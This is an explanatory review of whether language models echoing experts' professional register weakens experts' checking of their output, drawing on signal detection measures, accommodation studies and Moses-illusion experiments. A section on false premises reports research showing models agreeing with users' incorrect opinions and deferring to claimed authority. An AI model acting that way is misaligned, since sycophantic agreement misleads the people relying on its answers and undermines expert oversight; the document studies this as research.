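# How an AI's use of expert language affects whether experts catch its errors

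## What register matching is and how missed errors are measured

Register matching means answering people in the kind of language they use themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to do this, so a lawyer who asks a question in legal terms often gets an answer in legal terms. Specialists may find this convenient because the answers are shorter and more exact. But models still make mistakes, and in professional work the safeguard is often an expert who reads the output before anyone acts on it. If experts check an answer less carefully when it sounds like a colleague's than when it sounds like a patient leaflet, register matching weakens that safeguard.

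In an invented example, a cardiologist asks a model whether a patient with a mechanical mitral valve and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to clots) can come off warfarin, an anticoagulant that requires regular blood tests. One answer reads, "Yes. The patient can stop warfarin and take apixaban, 5 mg twice a day. It prevents clots equally well, and there is no need for regular blood tests." The other reads, "Yes. Mechanical MVR with AF: stop warfarin, start apixaban 5 mg bd. Equivalent thromboembolic protection, no INR monitoring." Both make the same wrong recommendation. Patients with mechanical valves should stay on warfarin because apixaban does not protect them well enough. Cardiologists know this, but it is uncertain whether one at the end of a long clinic is equally likely to notice the mistake in both versions.

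A register is a variety of language that suits a situation or group. The term dates from 1956 and caught on in the 1960s among linguists who wanted to separate variation by use from variation by user. A cardiologist from Glasgow has the same dialect all day, but she writes to a colleague in one register and to her sister in another. Linguists have never agreed on the term's exact limits, but in a broad sense a professional register includes a profession's vocabulary, phrasing, abbreviations and document formats. A model can match the register a user writes in, or one it has reason to assume suits them. For example, it may answer a casually worded question in clinical language if the user's profile mentions a hospital job.

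Convergence, or linguistic accommodation, is a narrower idea than register matching. It is a measurable shift of one speaker's wording towards the other's. Either can occur without the other. A model might pick up a user's pronouns and conjunctions without using any professional idiom, or write fluent clinical shorthand to a user who has not yet typed a clinical term.

Convergence is a concept from communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and other social psychologists began to develop in the 1970s. According to the theory, people move towards a partner's way of talking to win approval and to be easier to understand, and move away from it to mark a difference. Listeners usually respond well to convergence, but much depends on the motive they attribute to the speaker. In Giles's work, French Canadian listeners responded more favourably to an English Canadian who switched to French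 when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced the switch. It is unclear how far this applies to machines. An expert who knows that a chatbot matches everyone's language has good reason to give the match no weight, but may still be influenced by it.

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. Readers tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true or familiar. Fluency also depends on the reader. For example, a cardiologist can read "mechanical MVR with AF" effortlessly, though most people would read it slowly.

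Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it contradicts other evidence or one's own knowledge. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A cardiologist who approves the apixaban answer makes an error of commission. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attributes much of this deference to trust in a system's apparent expertise, especially where the data are so specialised that people feel unqualified to object.

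That explanation fits a novice better than a cardiologist, but expertise does not reliably protect people either. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and beginners become complacent about automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice did not eliminate the problem. The review is much older than chatbots that write like doctors, so it is evidence about experts' vigilance in general and does not show whether register affects it.

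A domain expert is a person with the training or professional experience to judge the content at issue. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A cardiologist, for example, can be an expert on heart valves without knowing much about how language models fail.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

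The worry about register matching breaks down into four steps:

1. Models match the register of their expert users.
2. Matched text is easier for experts to read, or seems to come from a colleague.
3. Experts give such text less scrutiny.
4. Experts therefore miss more errors.

Each step in the chain needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail. There is some evidence for the start of the chain. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that ChatGPT shifted towards its users' wording considerably more than the users shifted towards ChatGPT's. However, the conversations came from the general public, and Blevins measured word choice, which is only one part of a professional register. No published study seems to have tested the whole chain by varying register alone and then counting the errors that experts miss.

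Step 2 contains two mechanisms: ease of reading and the impression that a colleague wrote the text. Ease of reading should affect anyone who has learned the register, whoever they believe the author is. The impression of a colleague depends on that belief, so it should be weaker when readers know a machine wrote the answer and stronger when the text is unlabeled, as in a draft letter in the hospital's own template. A researcher could begin to separate the two effects by telling only half of the readers where the text came from.

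There are also two rival predictions. The first is that register matching helps experts catch errors because the language is familiar. A specialist who reads plain English has to translate it back into the terms she thinks in, which uses attention she could have spent on checking. Technical terms also tend to be narrower than everyday words ("blood thinner" could mean any of several drugs), so there are fewer ways to read a wrong one as correct. If this prediction is right, requiring models to write plainly to experts would do harm.

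The other rival prediction is that style makes no difference, because experts judge content. On this view, the cardiologist would reject the apixaban answer in any wording because of what she knows about mechanical valves. This is plausible, since most professionals have spent years reading colleagues whose prose was better or worse than their ideas, which is decent practice at judging content separately from style.

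### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

The natural way to test these predictions is to give experts some wrong answers and count how many they catch. The share of wrong answers that a reader flags is the hit rate. This rate alone can badly mislead, because a reader who flags every answer scores perfectly without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes" each time when asked whether the face is familiar. The score is 100%, but a person with complete amnesia who always said "yes" would score the same. Mixing in new faces solves this problem. Similarly, a test of whether readers catch AI errors should include correct answers and record the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the reader wrongly flags. Wixted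 notes that researchers still quite often test only one kind of item.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, is a way to combine the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for studying how well people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and lists being able to notice the relevant cues as one precondition. Poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training can make this harder.

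The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but a correct answer can look odd because it is surprising, and a wrong one can look ordinary. Plotting how often each degree of suspicion occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for correct answers and one further to the right for wrong answers. The reader flags an answer whenever suspicion passes some threshold.

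Two numbers describe the reader. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reader tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, written c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the reader's threshold. A higher c means that the reader needs more evidence before objecting, and so raises fewer flags. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

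d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning of a positive c.

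Wixted gives an example of two participants in the face test who have about the same d′, 2.0, but different percentages of correct answers. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly says "old" to 16% of the new ones, for an overall score of 84% correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also says "old" to half of the new ones, for an overall score of 74%. The second participant scores lower because they say "old" more readily, not because their memory is worse.

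### A worked example

Suppose an expert reads 100 AI answers in plain text, 20 of them wrong, and then an equally hard set written in her own professional register. The table shows her results with plain text and two ways matched text might affect them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors missed (of 20) | Correct answers flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
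| Plain text | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 6 | 8 |
| Matched text: slower to object | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 10 | about 3 |
| Matched text: worse at discriminating | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 10 | 8 |

For plain text, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.81, and halving their sum and reversing the sign gives a c of 0.38.

In the "slower to object" case, she misses ten errors instead of six, and missed errors are what matter to a patient. But her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones has hardly changed. Her false alarms have also dropped, which shows that she has become more reluctant to object to anything.

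In the "worse at discriminating" case she also misses ten errors, but she flags as many correct answers as before. Her discrimination, d′, falls from 1.81 to 1.28. The criterion, c, rises from 0.38 to 0.64 because it is measured from the midpoint between the correct and wrong answers, and that midpoint moves when the wrong answers look more like the correct ones. Her threshold stays where it was relative to the correct answers, so the rise in c doesn't mean she trusts the AI more.

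Reporting only the percentage of correct judgements would be misleading, because it can rise even when an expert misses more errors. With plain text, the expert judges 86 of the 100 answers correctly. When she is more reluctant to object, she judges about 87 correctly but misses four more errors. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the false alarms she avoids outnumber the additional errors she misses.

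Whether she *should* be slower to object depends on the stakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are designing a test of how well job candidates work with AI, give the standard formula for the best threshold. It is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a given degree of suspicion must be for a wrong answer than for a correct one before flagging is worthwhile. In words:

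best threshold = (share of correct answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (value of leaving a correct answer alone + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the first part equals 4, so the best threshold is also 4 if the stakes are the same on both sides. A reader's actual threshold on this scale is e raised to the power of c × d′. The expert's threshold is about 2.0 with plain text and about 4.6 when matched text makes her more reluctant to object, so her threshold with matched text is closer to the best one.

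If a needless flag counts as one unit of harm and a missed error as four, the best threshold drops to 1, and she is too slow to object in both conditions. The total harm is 32 units with plain text and about 43 with matched text. Cardiology is presumably closer to this case, since a needless flag often takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can cause a stroke.

The two effects also call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined instead. After a 1949 address on how often radiologists disagreed about the same X-ray, differing criteria turned out to be part of the cause. Radiologists then learned to read all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a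 high threshold.

For AI answers, this suggests that if register matching only makes experts more reluctant to object, a warning about how many errors to expect might be enough. If it makes them worse at telling errors from correct statements, a warning would lead them to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They would then need more time, access to the sources, or text in a different style.

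Changes in d′ and c are only a loose guide to why a reader misses errors. A reader who skims gathers less evidence from each answer, which should lower d′. A reader who thinks a competent colleague wrote the text should demand more evidence before objecting, which should raise c. But fluent text might also make every answer, right or wrong, look a little truer. Both curves would then shift left by the same amount, and with a fixed threshold, c would rise and d′ would stay the same, just as if the reader had decided to be more trusting.

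### What can distort the measures

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ varies with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. A small gap in d′, such as the one between 1.81 and 1.75, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. To check the assumption, researchers need graded ratings instead of simple flags, for instance on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right", because each step on the scale acts as a separate threshold.

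A more ordinary problem is that experts' time is expensive, so a study may give each of them only a handful of wrong answers. Even with 20 wrong answers in each condition, one reader's drop from 14 hits to 10 could easily be chance. The difference in hit rates is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.15. Also, a reader who catches every error has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of wrong answers, and adjusts false alarms the same way. An expert who catches four errors out of four then gets a hit rate of 0.90.

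To score detection, researchers must know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. Peh and colleagues first instructed the AI to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. They now use code to insert the errors after the AI has written its draft, following types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content. They also want to include true but surprising statements next to the errors, because a test that counts only caught errors gives high scores to people who distrust everything.

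Not all studies define hits and false alarms this way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, and defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Under these definitions, greater trust raises both rates, whereas in the worked example it lowers both. If a cardiologist first chose warfarin and then accepted the AI's incorrect answer of apixaban, that would be a false alarm under the paper's definitions but a miss under those used above.

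## How closely language models follow a user's wording and level of expertise

The hypothesis assumes that models match the register of their expert users. There is good evidence that models pick up individual words from users, but much less evidence that they adopt a whole professional register.

### Wording

Blevins studied WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them. Blevins kept conversations with two to ten exchanges and sampled up to 5,000 in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The measure of convergence is the difference between two rates:

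convergence = P(reply uses feature | user used it) − P(reply uses feature)

Suppose that users write "medication" in 20 of 100 exchanges. ChatGPT uses the word in 12 of its replies in those 20 exchanges and in 8 of its replies in the other 80. Its rate is 12/20, or 0.60, when the user wrote the word and 20/100, or 0.20, overall, so the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A score of zero would mean that the user's choice of word made no difference.

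Blevins applied this measure to two kinds of words. Function words are small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles, conjunctions and negations, which people mostly choose without thinking. For nouns, Blevins took the 100 most frequent in each collection and, where possible, kept only those with a synonym, so that using one was a real choice. For comparison, Blevins also scored two collections of English conversations between people. These are the English results:

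| Who adapts to whom | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People to each other, technical support chats | 0.103–0.104 | 0.020–0.022 |

ChatGPT's convergence score was about three times its users' for nouns and about twice theirs for function words, and it was higher in all eight languages. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, so the gap comes from ChatGPT adapting more than people do. Convergence did not consistently grow or shrink during conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT adapts to an expert's wording about as much in its first reply as in later ones.

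The noun score probably overstates how far ChatGPT adapts its style. If someone asks why a "function" in their code fails, the reply will use the word "function" because that is the topic. The overall rate in the formula covers conversations on every topic, so sharing a topic raises the score even if ChatGPT doesn't adapt its style. People who talk to each other also share topics, and they score much lower, but they seldom ask each other to rewrite a pasted text, a common request to chatbots.

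Function words have a different problem. The score also equals the share of messages without the feature, multiplied by the difference between the reply rates with and without it. In the example, 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40, as before. If nearly every message contains a feature, the score will be close to zero however responsive the replies are. ChatGPT's long answers almost always contain an article, so its users had little room to score highly on articles. The two-to-one ratio for function words is therefore less reliable than the gap for nouns, since most messages lack any given noun.

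The ChatGPT models in WildChat were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Blevins cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found a similar imbalance in 1,319 English conversations with the later GPT-4o. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested sixteen versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, open models from Google and Meta. The researchers took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had each model write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards, so they could compare each new line with the original.

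In 79% of the combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human had. Versions trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally converged less than versions without that training, though they repeated more proper nouns. Larger models converged slightly less, but the difference was not significant. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models converge because they learn in their basic training to continue a text in the style in which it began.

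Other research suggests that models copy some features of a user's writing but not others. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks. They varied the quality of the English in each request by having a model translate Chinese requests at set levels of proficiency. Poor spelling and grammar in a request led to few extra errors in the reply, but requests with richer vocabulary and clearer organisation received replies with the same qualities. If the same is true of professional language, an expert who types a hurried, misspelled clinical question could get a polished reply in her own professional language. Another model scored the writing, and its ratings of learners' essays correlated only moderately (0.47) with the writers' known proficiency.

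The newest evidence is Xia (2026), *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, which covers current models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Xia took 400 real hospital cases and, without changing the medical facts, rewrote the patient's complaint and history in six registers: neutral medical prose, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal, and highly health-literate with precise terminology. When the case was in simple language, the models tended to repeat the patient's phrase for the main symptom, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest", instead of using the standard term, "retrosternal crushing pain". Their use of standard terms for the main symptom fell from 40.4% to 10.7%.

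The rest of the answer hardly changed. Xia also measured how much text two answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to the simple and neutral versions of a case overlapped almost as much as repeated answers to the same version, with a difference of less than 0.01. So these models echoed the patient's description of the symptom but did not write the whole answer in the patient's register. Xia's instructions probably contributed, since they required every answer to list a diagnosis, alternatives, next steps and warning signs. The health-literate version provides little evidence about experts, because the neutral version already used the language of medical records.

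Other evidence suggests that models match their users' style less closely than people match each other's. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, also analysed WildChat, but with a different measure. For each of eight types of function word, they divided the difference between the two speakers' rates of use by the sum of those rates, then subtracted the result from 1. ChatGPT and its users averaged about 68%, whereas conversations between people usually score between 83% and 94%.

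This is compatible with Blevins's results. Suppose articles make up 4% of a user's words and 8% of ChatGPT's. Their score for articles is 1 − 4/12, or 67%, even if ChatGPT uses more articles whenever the user does. Blevins's measure captures that responsiveness and ignores the constant gap. Together, the two results suggest that ChatGPT has its own style and adjusts it only partly towards the user's. How far ChatGPT falls short of human conversations is uncertain, because the human range is a general guideline for the measure and does not come from people doing the same tasks.

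Adaptation to social groups also seems limited. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave four models unfinished Reddit and YouTube texts by people of different socioeconomic status. The models changed their style only slightly and often produced a caricature. They were better at emulating people of higher status. They may therefore be better at emulating professionals' prose too, but this experiment did not compare professions.

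### Level of expertise

A model can also match its answer to a user's apparent level of knowledge. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from June 2024. The study used GPT-4-Turbo to classify expertise as novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user from the user's messages alone, and Copilot from its messages alone. It also estimated the user's level from Copilot's messages, which gives a rough idea of the reader Copilot seemed to be addressing.

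Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations, although only about 7% of users were at those levels and 64% were novices. Copilot therefore mostly didn't match its users' level, and a specialist would usually have received specialist language even if it had ignored who was asking. Whether the familiar language comes from adaptation or from a default may not affect the specialist's ability to catch errors. But it does affect the remedy, because if a developer only stopped a model from adapting to users, the model would still use expert language by default.

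Similarly, Copilot's answers seemed to be written for someone more expert than the user in 57% of conversations, and for someone less expert in only 4%.

Experts appear to dislike answers below their level. Palta and colleagues used a model to estimate user satisfaction from each transcript, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average score fell below zero once the user was one level above Copilot, and it kept falling as the gap widened. The correlation between the gap and satisfaction was moderate for complex tasks (−0.29) and almost absent for simple ones (−0.04). Users also tended to write more when Copilot's level was similar to their own. These are only correlations, and the level of language might have no effect. For example, hard questions might both lead to weak answers and annoy people.

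The classification's definition of an expert included using specialised terms, so the label partly measures how users write rather than what they know. A professor who asks a short question in plain words could easily count as a novice. Three of the researchers checked the labels on 150 conversations, using a simpler three-level scale, and agreed with the classifier at least 70% of the time, but they were also judging from the text.

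Park, Tark and Gong (2026) ran a harder test in *ExPerT*, comparing a classifier's labels with users' ratings of their own expertise. The classifier they built, inspired by the one Palta and colleagues used, was off by an average of 1.3 steps on the five-step scale, compared with 1.6 for random guessing. In one case, a student who claimed expert knowledge asked for "everything" about two methods of scheduling computer processes, and a model given only the text labelled the student a novice. Self-ratings can be wrong too, but it is hard to infer expertise from a question alone.

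ExPerT tries to judge users' expertise better by also using their typing rhythm, since people tend to type technical terms faster and more evenly in fields they know. Park and colleagues recruited 40 university students, who asked 1,270 questions while researching set topics in chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise before each question, then saw two answers in random order without knowing which was which. One was a standard answer from a version of GPT-4o, and the other came from the same model with instructions to write for someone at the student's level. The instructions for experts called for "dense, information-rich responses".

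Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the standard answers and 4.36 for the answers tailored to the students' own ratings. Park and colleagues tested tailoring to ExPerT's guesses in a follow-up with 16 of the students and a newer model, GPT-5.3. Satisfaction was 3.59 without tailoring, 4.01 with tailoring to self-ratings and 3.98 with tailoring to the guesses. Since the model received the same question each time, it evidently adapted less on its own than the students would have liked.

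There is little data on experts. Only 45 of the 1,270 questions came from self-rated experts on the topic, who were students rather than practising professionals. In the follow-up, self-rated experts gave the standard answers 3.52 and the answers tailored to their self-ratings 4.28, but on only 25 questions.

The students also took a nine-question quiz, but it cannot show whether tailoring helped them learn, because every student saw both kinds of answer. Park and colleagues report the scores by level of expertise. Novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, and proficient and expert students scored above 7. The difference may simply reflect what they knew beforehand. The rise in satisfaction also does not show whether students were better or worse at noticing mistakes.

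Some evaluations of AI models directly reward tailoring answers to the user's expertise. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a theme called "expertise-tailored communication". *LikeBench* (2025), which evaluates how likeable models are, includes a five-point scale for adapting to the user's knowledge. The top mark requires a "perfect match to user's expertise level" that is "neither condescending nor overwhelming", while an assistant that matches only some of the time gets a 3. A wrong answer pitched at the right level could still score well on this scale. If developers train models to score highly on such scales, the models are likely to match users' register more, regardless of how this affects experts' ability to catch errors.

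### False premises and claims of authority

Models can follow a user's assumptions as well as their words. Suppose a cardiologist asks what dose of apixaban suits a patient with a mechanical valve. She wrongly assumes that apixaban is suitable, and a model that gives a dose without correcting her repeats the mistake. This error is especially hard for an expert to catch, because she would have to notice that her own belief is wrong when the answer seems to confirm it.

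Models can accept false premises from patients. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians reviewed the answers that models including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to cancer patients' questions. The answers were generally good, but the models often failed to correct misconceptions in the questions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models corrected such misconceptions in cancer questions less than half of the time.

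Yun and colleagues also tested whether technical language affects models' answers. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The evidence was the same each time, so the conclusion should have been the same too. One technical question asked about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", while its plain version asked about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer".

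Framing a question positively or negatively swayed the models slightly, and about equally with technical and plain wording. With technical wording, two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.1% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 71.5% of the time. With plain wording, the figures were 75.5% and 71.9%. In longer conversations where the user kept pressing one view, agreement fell further, from 78.4% to 70.7%. However, a negative question is a milder push than a false premise, and the models were given the trial summaries.

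A user can also claim authority outright, which might make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed level of expertise (beginner, intermediate or advanced) changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It points out that the earlier experiment paired expertise and questions at random, so that a novice in statistics might be asking about quantum computing, and that it relied on users stating their own expertise, which models may discount. When the claimed authority was in the same field as the question, with medical roles for medical questions, models deferred more to people of higher standing. This setup is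 closer to professional use, since a cardiologist normally asks about cardiology.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also found that models generally gave way more often when a user who disagreed with them claimed to be an expert in the field. Claimed expertise raised the baseline tendency to give way in Mistral 3.2 and Qwen2.5, but in GPT-5.4 it changed only how the model's uncertainty affected that tendency. Deferring to a specialist when unsure is reasonable if she is right, but if she is wrong, she loses a second opinion that might have corrected her.

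These experiments vary the framing of a question or the user's stated credentials. A more relevant test would state the same false premise in expert and in plain language and count how often models correct each version. If models correct the expert version less often, experts would face more of the errors they are least likely to notice, even if expert language had no effect on how carefully they read.

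### Whether expert wording earns more accurate answers

If questions in expert language get better answers, experts may have good reason to check less carefully when an answer matches their language. The best threshold for objecting depends on the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. If expert wording reduced the error rate from 10% to 8%, that ratio would rise from 9 to 11.5. With the same stakes, a reader should require about 28% more evidence of an error before flagging an answer.

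Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which GPT-4 with access to sources supported its answers to medical experts better than its answers to the general public. It fully supported only 30% of its answers to the public. But experts ask different questions and include different details, so their wording may not explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues tried to hold the meaning of each request constant, and found that prompts in better English got slightly better replies. Each one-point rise on a four-point scale of prompt quality was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Content and spelling and punctuation had the largest effects, while vocabulary mattered less. The weaker prompts may have lost some meaning in translation, since human raters gave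 the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving it. The tasks were writing tasks, so a better reply was not necessarily more factually accurate.

Diagnosis is a better test of accuracy, and Xia found that register had almost no effect on diagnostic accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.9% to 99.1% of the Chinese cases, depending on the register, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 97.5% to 98.2%. The results were similar in English. For each of the five strongest models, accuracy in the best and worst registers differed by less than three percentage points, and it did not steadily decline as the wording moved away from standard medical prose. The cases were complete records of common illnesses with typical symptoms. Xia notes that a patient's style could matter more in conversation, where it affects what the model asks next.

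Three percentage points is a lot, though, for someone deciding how carefully to check. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate was 0.9% in its best register and 2.1% in its worst, more than twice as high. Among 400 cases, that is roughly four errors against eight, which could easily be chance. Xia's results show that any effect on overall accuracy is small, but they cannot rule out differences in error rates that would justify a noticeably different threshold.

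Even if expert questions get better answers, an answer's language is a poor reason to trust it. The advantage would come from the question, which the expert wrote and can assess herself. A model told to write for specialists will use the same terminology whether or not its answer is correct.

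## Experts who miss errors in their own field: the Moses illusion experiments

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", even though they know the man in the story was Noah. This mistake, the Moses illusion, is the best-known example of what psychologists call knowledge neglect, in which a person has the knowledge to reject a claim but doesn't use it. A cardiologist who approved apixaban for a patient with a mechanical valve would be making the same kind of mistake.

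The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be flawed, and four were. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), participants answered 52.3% of the flawed questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. A psychologist reports in The Conversation that the figure was 80% for the Moses question alone.

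In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked people to judge statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and the miss rate fell to 26.5%. Checking an AI's answer is more like judging a statement than answering a trivia question, so this lower rate may be the better guide to how often people miss an AI's errors. But the new wording also put the wrong name at the start of the sentence, where it is easier to notice.

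People seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think was meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to take the questions literally and others to ignore small slips. Ignoring slips was the easier task. If people had noticed the slips and then overlooked them, it should have been harder, because it takes an additional step.

Speckmann and Unkelbach more directly ruled out politeness as an explanation. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them flawed, and "can't say" was always one of the options. The students still fell for 49% of the flawed questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only slightly.

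The students answered "can't say" to about 39% of the flawed questions and 11% of the sound ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.8, so the students were poor at telling flawed questions from sound ones and also reluctant to object. Lack of knowledge explains few of the misses. In their second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach tested each person's knowledge afterwards, and excluding the facts people didn't know reduced the miss rate only from 54% to 52%.

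### Why a wrong word passes

The leading explanation is that readers accept a partial match between a sentence and what they remember. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) describes a two-stage process in which readers first check quickly for signs of a mismatch and inspect the sentence carefully only if they find one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, so "Moses" fits well enough to pass the first check. The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used "Nixon" instead.

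People can also miss a wrong name because it sounds like the right one. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. They knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician, but he shares a surname with the astronaut Neil Armstrong. People missed these swaps about as often as Moses-type swaps, and they missed swaps between names similar in both sound and meaning even more often.

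In *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) see such mistakes as side effects of habits that usually serve people well. Most of what people read is true, and checking all of it against memory would take too much effort, so they accept whatever is close enough to what they remember.

On this account, the apixaban error is hard to catch because apixaban and warfarin are both anticoagulants that doctors prescribe for atrial fibrillation. Recommending an antibiotic instead would be easier to catch, like replacing Moses with Nixon. Language models learn to produce likely text, so their errors may often be plausible and close to the right answer, but these experiments did not test machine-written errors.

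### What expertise changes

People know some facts far better than the details of Noah's Ark, such as facts from their own field that they have probably met many times. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked whether the illusion disappears when the error contradicts one of these facts. Their experts were graduate students in biology and history, so expertise here meant advanced training, not professional practice.

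Biologists and historians answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One history question was about which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in, though they were searching for gold. A biology question in this line of research reads, "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" Each group was less likely than the other to answer flawed questions in its own field, but both still missed errors there.

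Each group caught more errors in its own subject, so the difference can't be explained by one group simply being more careful. The experts still missed some of the wrong words when Cantor and Marsh printed them in bold and underlined them, so they weren't simply skipping over them. They apparently looked at the words and accepted them. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even well-learned knowledge doesn't always come to mind when a reader needs it.

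This weakens one of the rival predictions, that style makes no difference because experts judge content. If experts don't always compare a sentence with what they know, its wording could influence whether they do. But Cantor and Marsh did not vary the wording, so their results don't show that it has this effect.

The results also count against the strongest version of the worry about register matching. Experts presumably find material in their own field easier to read than other people do. If ease of reading were the main influence, they would have missed more errors there, but they missed fewer. But training increases both knowledge and ease of reading, so the biologists might have caught even more errors if the biology questions had been harder to read.

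The partial-match account suggests why expertise helps. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier note that experts separate the concepts in their field more sharply. For example, bird experts distinguish warblers from finches faster than novices do. Warfarin and apixaban probably seem less alike to a cardiologist than to a patient who thinks of both as blood thinners, so the cardiologist should be more likely to notice if one is swapped for the other.

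Careful reading also helps, but only partly. The Conversation describes experiments in which people read short stories containing false facts, such as that Saturn is the largest planet. Slowing down a recorded version or printing the key facts in red made people *more* likely to repeat the errors in a later quiz. People who judged whether each sentence contained an error repeated fewer of them, but still caught only about 30%, though they knew enough to catch at least 70%. They were not experts and the texts were fiction, but a busy professional is unlikely to check a routine draft much more carefully than they did.

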